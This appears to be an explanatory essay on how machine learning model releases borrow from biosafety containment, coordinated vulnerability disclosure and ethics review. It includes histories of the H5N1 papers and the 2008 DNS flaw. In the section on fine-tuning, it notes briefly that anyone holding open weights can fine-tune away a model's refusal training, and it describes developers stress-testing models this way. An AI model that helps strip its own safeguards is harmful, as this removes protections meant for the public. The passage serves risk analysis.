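# How biosafety, computer security and institutional review boards shaped the release of machine learning models

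## What is decided when a machine learning model is released

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a program runs through many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a release as letting people other than the developer use the trained model, study it, change it or build it into their own systems.

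Some models can do harm if misused. Since 2019, people who decide on releases have sought guidance from three older sources: biosafety, computer security, and the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects. How much they can borrow from these depends on what a release contains, and "release" can mean several different things.

### The parts of a release

A developer can independently publish or hold back at least six things: the paper describing the model, the code, the training data, the weights, access to the model on the developer's servers, and a finished product. For example, OLMoE, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has appeared in all six forms. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMoE* that the model has 6.9 billion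 weights, of which 1.3 billion are used to process each token, and that it was trained on 5.1 trillion tokens of text.

The paper describes how to build the model. Each layer of the network contains 64 small sub-networks, and a learned router picks 8 of them for every token. The paper also reports design ideas that helped little or not at all in the team's experiments, which saves readers from trying them. Someone working from the paper alone would still have to write the code, assemble the data and pay for the training.

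Published code saves others from writing it themselves, though how much it helps depends on the code. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, points out that code for training on a single GPU (the type of processor used for most training) has far less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds.

OLMoE's training data contains about 3.1 billion documents, nearly all of them web pages. Anyone with the data can train a different model or look up what OLMoE was trained on. Without the data, outsiders cannot reproduce a model, and they struggle to check whether the questions in a test were already in the training text. *Instella* (2025) makes this complaint about popular models whose developers publish little beyond the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a related family of Ai2 models, treats weights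 as only the last product of a long process. Researchers have used the data and intermediate versions of fully open models to study how a model changes during training and what it memorises. For OLMoE, Ai2 published a snapshot of the weights from every 5,000 training steps.

The final weights are files that anyone who downloads them can use to run the model immediately, without asking permission, because the developer has already done the training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A developer may also release the weights of only some of its models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides training recipes and results for all its models, but only 16 sets of weights got clearance for release, so anyone who wants one of the other 48 models has to train it again.

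With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. A visitor to Ai2's Playground website can do little more than type a prompt and read OLMoE's answer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes this kind of access from an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send the requests. An API lets outsiders build products on a model and test it at scale, and some developers also let customers adapt the model through it.

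People can use a finished product without technical skill. Ai2's *OLMoE, meet iOS* announced an app in February 2025 that runs the model on an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, with no internet connection. Ai2 compressed the weights to make them fit, which slightly lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, from 66.4 to 63.6. Prompts never leave the phone, which is good for privacy but also means that Ai2 can't see what people do with the app, just as it can't see what they do with the downloaded files. The owner of a chatbot on a website can read the traffic, though the chatbot may look much the same to its user.

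Developers have several motives for withholding parts of a system. Solaiman lists intellectual property, privacy and the consent of the people in the data as reasons to withhold data, and competition and misuse as reasons to withhold training code. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart. Partnership on AI warns that a company may adopt an overly restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect its property.

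### Fine-tuning, and why nobody can recall weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. This can change a model's performance substantially. After its main training, OLMoE solved 3 per cent of the problems in a standard set of school mathematics questions. It solved 40.5 per cent after Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 608,000 examples of instructions and answers. They attribute the increase to the extra mathematics among the examples.

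Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on examples they choose. Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and others can use it to undo that training. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that only one person needs to do this, because that person can share the altered copy with everyone else. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly, and they also give full consideration to the benefits of openness.

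A developer who plans to publish weights therefore has to consider what others could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its staff simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger one for harmful biological, chemical and hacking skills, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An internal advisory group concluded that even these versions stayed below the capability level that OpenAI calls High. This was the right thing to test, but OpenAI was judging its own product against attacks its own staff had thought of.

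Hosting a model gives the developer more control after release than offering it for download. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a user, or shut the model down. These measures work because every request passes through the host's machines. A downloaded copy runs on someone else's machine and sends the developer nothing, so the developer cannot inspect or refuse requests. Deleting the developer's original file also leaves the downloaded copies intact.

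Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take one down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. A developer that hosts its own model can also fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only release the fix and hope that people install it. Some developers try to stay in contact with their users. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which also releases its data and code, distributes its weights through a download page that records each user's agreement to a use policy and is used to send out updates. People who get the files from someone else bypass this page.

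A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later, but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Even hosted access gives the developer only partial control, since users can share passwords and keep what they have learned or saved after being cut off. Not everyone who can download weights has the means to use them. OLMoE fits on a phone, but Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need a great deal of computing power to run and fine-tune, which confines the danger from those models mainly to well-funded actors.

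The properties of open weights that worry people are closely related to the ones they want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw the model or to monitor its use. A hospital that must keep patient records in the building, for example, wants a local copy because nobody outside can monitor its use.

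### Misuse, accident and slower harm

Release decisions have to account for different kinds of harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, concentrate on deliberate misuse, in which someone intends harm and a model makes it easier to carry out or more convincing. Their examples come from synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images and text that software generates or alters. By 2019, criminals had used synthetic voices to steal money, and harassers had put journalists' faces into fake videos.

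A released model can also cause harm by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which people fine-tuned a model on ordinary, harmless data and unintentionally weakened its safeguards. A flaw in a popular open-weight model can also spread to every product other companies build on it.

Other harms to society build gradually rather than through any single act. Once people know that convincing fake video exists, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention claims of fakery that were used to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. They also describe a longer process in which people who spread disinformation use synthetic media to win power, then use that power to weaken whatever might have stopped them.

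Withholding a model prevents some of these harms better than others. It works best against misuse, because it keeps the tool from at least some of the people who would abuse it. It may even be counterproductive against accidents, because outside users find flaws that the developer missed, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can count on this. It hardly helps against the politician who calls an inconvenient recording fake, since he doesn't need access to a model to do so.

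Developers also cannot solve the problem by building only harmless models. Dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tools can serve both helpful and harmful ends, is common in machine learning because much of the research aims at general abilities. A model that corrects grammar and translates can also polish a fraudulent email. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of convincing dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them at scale. In both cases the harmful use relies on the ability the researchers set out to create. A host can at least look at what a user is doing and judge the purpose, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that chance.

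### The habit of openness

Machine learning researchers already had a strong habit of publishing everything when they came to these questions. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe norms of sharing data, algorithms, models and papers freely, both to spread the benefits of research across society and to speed up science by letting researchers criticise and build on one another's work. Partnership on AI considers the move to open-access publishing, despite pressure to stay with traditional closed journals, one of the field's major successes. It also argues that secrecy encourages groupthink and deprives researchers of the corrections that come when others repeat their experiments.

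Another argument for openness is that if only a few laboratories can examine the strongest models, those laboratories decide how the technology develops. Ovadya and Whittlestone treat this concentration of power as a drawback of restriction that a developer must weigh against the risk of misuse, and they doubt that people who rank the two differently will soon agree. Solaiman cites a survey that found a related split among language technology researchers, about half of whom held that professionals should bear ethical responsibility for the misuse of systems they release.

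Institutions can sustain the habit of publishing openly even when individual researchers have doubts. Partnership on AI imagines a team that judges its training data too risky to publish, then has its paper rejected because the conference requires all data to be public.

Solaiman charted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that they tended to be open until 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. Releases then became more restricted, especially for the most powerful models of large companies. Caution and commercial interest each explain some of that change, but the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

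### Three older fields

Biosafety protects laboratory workers and the public from the pathogens that researchers handle. Its best-known tool is a scale of four containment levels, from work on an open bench to work in rooms that staff enter through an airlock.

Computer security protects software users from attackers who exploit flaws in the software. Coordinated disclosure is the custom of telling the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker has time to fix it.

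Institutional review boards protect the human subjects of research from the researchers. A board judges each proposal before the work begins, and it can suspend or end a study it has approved.

In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone drew on biosafety, computer security and institutional review boards to list choices about what to release, when and to whom. But the practices in these fields developed under different conditions. Containment requires material that can be physically confined, disclosure requires a maker who can fix the flaw, and review requires a committee that learns of the work in time to stop it. The question is which of these practices carry over to machine learning models, which may be files that anyone can copy, and why some carry over when others do not.

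## Biosafety: containment levels and the dispute over publishing dangerous results

Biosafety has two scales, both running from 1 to 4, that people often confuse. A risk group classifies an agent, such as a bacterium or virus, by how severe a disease it causes, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Group 1 agents rarely make a healthy adult ill, while group 4 agents cause severe and often fatal disease that usually has no cure. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's rooms, equipment and working rules.

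St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* explains that the two scales correlate but are not equal. A risk assessment determines how closely they match in a given case. HIV, for example, belongs to risk group 3. Hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at level 2, but a laboratory that grows the virus in large amounts needs level 3 precautions.

### The four levels

The standard American description of the biosafety levels is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. Each level adds precautions to the one below.

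Level 1 is for agents such as the harmless strains of *E. coli* used in teaching. People work on an open bench, wear a laboratory coat and wash their hands. They still need training in the specific procedures and a scientist to supervise them.

Laboratories handle *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning, at biosafety level 2. They restrict entry during work and put a hazard sign on the door. Staff use a biosafety cabinet for any procedure that might throw droplets into the air. The cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench whose airflow carries particles away from the worker and into a filter.

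The bacterium that causes tuberculosis can infect someone who breathes it in, so laboratories grow it at level 3. Staff work with open containers only inside a cabinet. They enter the laboratory through two sets of self-closing doors, and the ventilation draws air in from the corridor to keep any leak in the room.

Ebola virus requires biosafety level 4. Workers either handle the virus through gloves built into a closed cabinet or wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The suits are kept at a pressure that pushes air outward if they tear. Workers in suits take a chemical shower before removing them and an ordinary shower afterwards. The laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilises everything that leaves. AI developers later modelled their "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels.

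### Who chooses the level

In the United States, the scientist who leads a project proposes a containment level, and an institutional biosafety committee reviews it. NIH requires the committee to have at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution. The committee can demand stricter containment or refuse approval. An institution that works at level 3 or 4 must also appoint a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and advises on emergencies. The Federal Select Agent Program also requires registration, background checks on staff and government inspections for a list of especially dangerous agents and toxins.

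The CDC and NIH manual is guidance, and much of the system is enforced through funding, because institutions that break NIH's rules can lose their grants. Those rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a project on an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. A draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would extend them to biological hazards generally.

The draft would loosen other controls, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). A committee now needs NIH's approval to lower the containment for any project. Under the draft, it could lower containment for risk group 2 without that approval, but first requests for groups 3 and 4 would still go to NIH. A single member could also approve some low-risk experiments for the whole committee, which current rules forbid.

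### From fixed levels to the risk of each activity

In 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to stop people from choosing a laboratory's level by the agent's risk group alone, a habit that a fixed scale encourages. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* bases precautions on a case-by-case assessment of the work. WHO defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard will cause harm and the severity of that harm. Every laboratory follows a set of core requirements and adds heightened measures if its assessment shows they are needed.

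The risk from the same virus depends on the procedure, the quantity and the skill of the worker. For example, WHO notes that people carry out rapid COVID-19 tests outside any laboratory, while isolating the live virus requires heightened controls. Cost was another reason for the change, since a country that builds a high-containment laboratory for work that doesn't need one has less to spend on testing patients.

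The flexible approach depends more on the assessor's judgement. An inspector can easily check whether a room has two sets of doors, but will find it harder to tell whether a scientist has underestimated the risk of a procedure. American practice combines risk assessment with the four levels, and the question remains open there too. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether biosafety levels would serve better.

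### Accidents and deliberate misuse

All these measures deal mainly with accidents. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure or release. It defines biosecurity as protecting dangerous agents, and critical information about them, against theft, misuse and intentional release.

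A locked door helps prevent both accidents and theft, but the two aims sometimes conflict. A sign naming the virus in a freezer warns the cleaner and also shows a thief where to look. Information is harder to contain, because a laboratory can keep every virus behind its filters and then publish instructions for making another. In 2011, two influenza papers forced American officials to decide how to handle this problem.

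### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

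NIH had funded both projects, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board, made up of outside experts, could only make recommendations. In December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would try to give public health officials and researchers access to the full versions if they had a genuine need for them. Both journals held the papers back while the debate continued.

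The board argued that a transmissible form of such a lethal virus could cause a catastrophe, and that most readers could learn what mattered without the redacted details. Opponents replied that people who monitor bird flu needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. They also doubted that redaction would work, since Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference and many people had seen the manuscripts. Countries that supplied virus samples might resent being denied the findings.

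In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, a group of mostly influenza specialists and health officials favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. American officials had failed to find a practical way to give the full papers only to approved readers. Export controls and freedom-of-information law were obstacles, and a document sent to so many people could easily leak.

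The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Fouchier had made clear that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than members had thought, and that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Members also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained afterwards that the choice of speakers and agenda had steered the meeting towards that result.

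The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and he applied under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

When the board reversed its advice, its members had new evidence. They also now had to choose between full publication and none, because nobody had built the means for limited circulation. The reversal therefore doesn't show that their first advice was wrong.

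Scientists still argue about whether anyone should have done the experiments. Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended them in 2012, arguing that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who campaigns against such research, rejects this defense. He objects that nobody weighed the risks and benefits beforehand and that the work could not predict the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus. The fact that a coronavirus caused that pandemic is a weak argument against preparing for influenza. His complaint about timing is stronger, because the board saw the work only after the papers were written.

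### American policy since 2012

The government published a new policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern", which is research that others could turn to serious harm with little or no modification. Agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment in work with 15 agents and toxins, and this review could begin before a manuscript was written. A 2014 policy also required universities and other research institutions to identify such work themselves and plan for its risks.

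In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research alters an agent, which may make it more transmissible or harmful. A 2017 policy replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services. Critics cited by *Reason* (2025), a libertarian magazine, say neither measure restricted much. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. *Reason* also says NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause, though NIH officials have denied that this work met the policy's definition.

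The Biden administration combined the separate rules in a single policy in May 2024. The policy kept the category of dual use research of concern and added pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) describes these as pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably and to cause moderate to severe disease. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that the policy vastly increased the number of agents and experiments needing review and placed heavy new burdens on institutions.

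The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

Under the policy of 20 July 2026, the U.S. Government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping an agent evade a vaccine and recreating an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) traces most of the seven to a 2004 report and concludes that the ban covers experiments like the two H5N1 experiments.

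Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but only after several checks. The lead scientist must declare the possibility in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the institution then helps assess the risks and draw up a plan to prevent the prohibited result, and a single national review body advises the funding agency. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no such risk. If funded work unexpectedly meets the definition, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report it can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

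The requirements for publication are much lighter. Journals "should consider" setting up special review for risky manuscripts, and a project's safety plan may include warning a publisher before submission. The main decision now comes at the funding stage, years before there are results to redact.

Most of this oversight system does not exist yet. The review body is due by mid-October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by mid-November. Projects flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures, and the government says it would need further legislation to stop all such work. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight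 of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease.

### Biology done on a computer

The older policies focused on laboratories that handle living material. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment to the government from the Institute for Progress, noted that these policies did not cover experiments done entirely on a computer. The think tank wanted to limit public access to computational tools that could help design a pathogen, and to reconsider publishing the best ones openly. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University likewise urged Congress to extend oversight to computational research and the private sector.

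Under the 2026 policy, a scientist may build a model or design a new agent on a computer without breaching the ban, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. An interagency group will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. Participants in an April 2025 National Academies workshop observed that computational work typically poses no danger by itself, because turning a design into a working pathogen still takes skill, money and a laboratory. But many of them also stressed that published data and models spread around the world immediately, and that nobody can then control access to them. A rule that applies only when someone proposes to make the agent will cover a scientist seeking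 a federal grant, but not a person who downloads the design and doesn't seek funding.

### How well the controls work

Engineers can test parts of the containment system directly, by measuring whether a filter traps particles or whether air flows into a room. Estimating how many infections the whole system prevents is much harder, because it requires a reliable count of accidents and some measure of how much work laboratories do. The United States has no complete national record of either.

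Accidents show that a high containment level does not guarantee safety. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus. The Taipei researcher worked in a level 4 laboratory. In Beijing the infection spread beyond the laboratory and killed one worker's mother. In 2014, CDC staff moved anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed dead from a level 3 laboratory to rooms with less protection. This potentially exposed dozens of colleagues, even though the laboratory's walls and filters had not failed. None of them fell ill.

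These cases became public, but many others may not have. Staff may not notice an exposure, or may keep quiet for fear of blame. The current rules require institutions to report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and the more serious exposures immediately. Outsiders can obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. The rules are narrow, however, and don't cover some accidents.

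NIH's draft would require institutions to use a standard form for incident reports and to post every report on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to the agency. Even a fuller count of accidents would need careful interpretation, because a laboratory that reports many may be more dangerous than others or may just report them more honestly.

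## Computer security: telling the maker of a flaw before the public

The two influenza papers described a danger that nobody could quickly fix. The maker of flawed software can usually fix it, and security researchers have based their publishing customs on that fact.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the maker meant to prevent, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is a program or set of instructions that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw or blocks its use. People in the field call the maker the vendor, even when volunteers make the software and give it away.

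A detailed description of a flaw helps the vendor write a patch and an attacker write an exploit. Most of the field's arguments are therefore about who should get the description first and how long everyone else should wait.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image file can take over a phone. Under coordinated disclosure, she first sends the phone's maker a private report, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem. They confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is and look for the same fault in their other products.

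An embargo follows, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. The engineers have to find the cause, change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else. If the flaw is in a component that other companies also use, those companies need to know too, but telling each one makes a leak more likely.

On the agreed date, the company releases the patch and describes the flaw in public. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, an identifier that everyone can use to refer to it. Users then have to install the update. Those who delay may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

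In practice, disclosure often doesn't follow a direct path. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a loop in which people who know about a flaw repeatedly ask what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, spread to thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports ever since. In its early years, the center generally waited for a patch before publishing anything.

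Some researchers complained that reporting flaws privately let vendors ignore the reports for as long as they liked. On Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, members posted detailed descriptions of flaws, sometimes with working exploits and often before a patch existed. This practice is called full disclosure. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier defends it by arguing that secrecy rests on two false assumptions: that hackers can't find the flaws on their own, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody else knows about.

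Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against full disclosure in 2001. He called it "information anarchy" and blamed published exploits for helping attackers create that year's destructive worms. Schneier replied in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001), with the idea of a window of exposure. He pictured a graph of the danger from a flaw over time, in which the area under the curve represents the total harm. The danger grows as more attackers learn of the flaw and shrinks as users install the patch, though it never returns to zero because many users never install it. Supporters of secrecy hope to reduce the area by keeping the curve low, while supporters of full disclosure hope to reduce it by bringing the curve down sooner.

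CERT/CC had already adopted a compromise. On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for example if attackers were already using the flaw or if fixing it required changing an established standard. It also continued to withhold exploits, as Government Technology reported. The 45-day rule remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

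Google's Project Zero, which has searched for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. Under a trial in 2020, the team waited the full 90 days to publish the details even if the vendor finished early. Willis (2021), writing for the team, explained the rule that replaced this one, which rewards vendors for patching early by giving users extra time to install the patch. According to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline. If there is no patch by day 90, it publishes immediately, unless the vendor has asked for a grace period and can finish within another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is 7 days.

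In July 2025 the team began a trial of earlier disclosure. Within about a week of contacting a vendor, it now publishes the names of the vendor and the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds the technical details as before. Google's Big Sleep project, which uses AI to look for flaws, joined the trial.

Willis (2025) attributes the change to what he calls the upstream patch gap. A chip company may fix its driver, the software that runs the chip, but phone makers that use the driver may take months to include the fix in an update. With early notice, they know to ask the chip company about the fix. He expects that revealing only that a product has a flaw will help attackers little, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

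Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, objects that Google benefits when its reports reduce confidence in competitors' products. A commenter replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six reports that had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's Android or Pixel products, which also gives some reassurance.

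The same page lists 57 resolved reports from 2026. Vendors took a median of 42 days to resolve them and exceeded 90 days only three times. The trial's main purpose was to get fixes from vendors to users faster, but the first user device known to have received the fix is listed as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports. So far, the public can rarely see how long fixes take to reach users.

### Coordination centres and information-sharing centres

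A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to contact, or may get no answer. A coordination centre such as CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the vendor on the researcher's behalf. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days before public disclosure start at the first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot delay disclosure by not replying. The researcher and vendor can still negotiate a different date. Coordination matters most when a flaw affects many vendors, because one company that publishes early exposes the customers of all the others.

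Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) circulate warnings within an industry. A presidential directive encouraged American companies to form them in 1998, and financial firms set up theirs the following year. If criminals attack one bank, it can send the others a description of the attack, with rules on who may pass it on. An ISAC may keep a warning among its members indefinitely, whereas CERT/CC intends to publish what it learns once vendors have had time to fix the flaw.

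### The DNS flaw of 2008

Early in 2008, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could trick a DNS server into storing a false answer, and the server would then send users who typed the bank's name to the attacker's site. The flaw was in the system's design, so products from many vendors had it.

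| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Sixteen experts meet at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a joint response |
| 8 July | Microsoft, Cisco, the Internet Systems Consortium and others release patches on the same day; Kaminsky asks other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days |
| 21 July | Thomas Dullien, a researcher outside the group, publishes a largely correct guess; the security firm Matasano posts a full explanation, then removes it after others have copied it |
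| 23 July | Two programmers publish working exploits |
| 31 July | Apple releases its patch |
| 6 August | Kaminsky presents the flaw at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas |

The vendors kept the secret for more than three months. They also chose a patch that made false answers much harder to plant but did not point directly to Kaminsky's method. The request for silence after 8 July was less successful, and the details came out after 13 days. That request covered thousands of researchers who had not agreed to keep quiet and who now knew that an important flaw existed.

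Those 13 days still helped. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test their DNS servers, and the share that failed fell from 86 per cent in the first few days to 52 per cent by about 24 July. His visitors were probably more careful than most, so these figures cannot be generalised to the whole internet. Apple did not release a patch until eight days after exploits became public.

### Does disclosure speed up patches, and does it increase attacks?

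In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, economists at Carnegie Mellon, tested the claim that publicity makes vendors patch faster. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and found that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

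The data come from 2001 to 2003, according to The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that replotted them. Disclosure wasn't random, so the flaws disclosed early may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits vendors' incentives, since other research from the same period found that a company's market value fell when someone disclosed a flaw in its product.

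Attacks are harder to predict. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, begin with a simple model in which an attacker strikes *k* computers at random, a share *n* of all computers runs the flawed software, and a share *θ* of those has the patch. The expected number of successful break-ins is *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*). If an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, 40 per cent of computers run the software and half of those are patched, 200 attempts would be expected to succeed.

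Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, but it also warns users. A patch increases *θ*, which makes attacks less profitable, but it can also show attackers where the flaw is and make an exploit easier to write. The three economists could not determine from the model which effect is larger, so they measured attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 of the vulnerabilities attracted any attacks.

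They analysed the counts in several ways. One compares changes over time between groups of flaws. Another, a regression, accounts for some flaws attracting more attacks than others regardless of their status. The table gives the change in attacks per computer per day.

| Event | Comparison of changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
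| Patching and publishing a secret flaw together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publication is associated with more attacks in both methods, but they give opposite results on whether patching a known flaw increases or reduces attacks. The estimate of 0.74 is also fragile, because it averages eight comparisons and the three from January 2003 account for all of the increase. By the autumn the difference was close to zero.

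A third analysis accounted for how long each flaw had been public and how long its patch had been available. In this analysis, patching a known flaw prevented about 31 attacks per computer per day. Arora and colleagues give this result the most weight, but it is hard to reconcile with honeypot averages of less than one attack per flaw per day, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Their finding on the timing of attacks is easier to interpret. When a flaw was published with a patch, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. This is consistent with attackers learning from patches.

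A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), reports that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, and that the risk of a first attack was higher. Publicity therefore seems to speed up both vendors and attackers. A private period with a deadline is a reasonable response because it keeps some pressure on the vendor while withholding the details from attackers. None of these studies shows whether a 45-day deadline is better than a 90-day one.

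### When disclosure helps security

Computer security experts often say that "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers in the Second World War learned that "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain how both can be good advice. He sorts disclosures into four cases, based on how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

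| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

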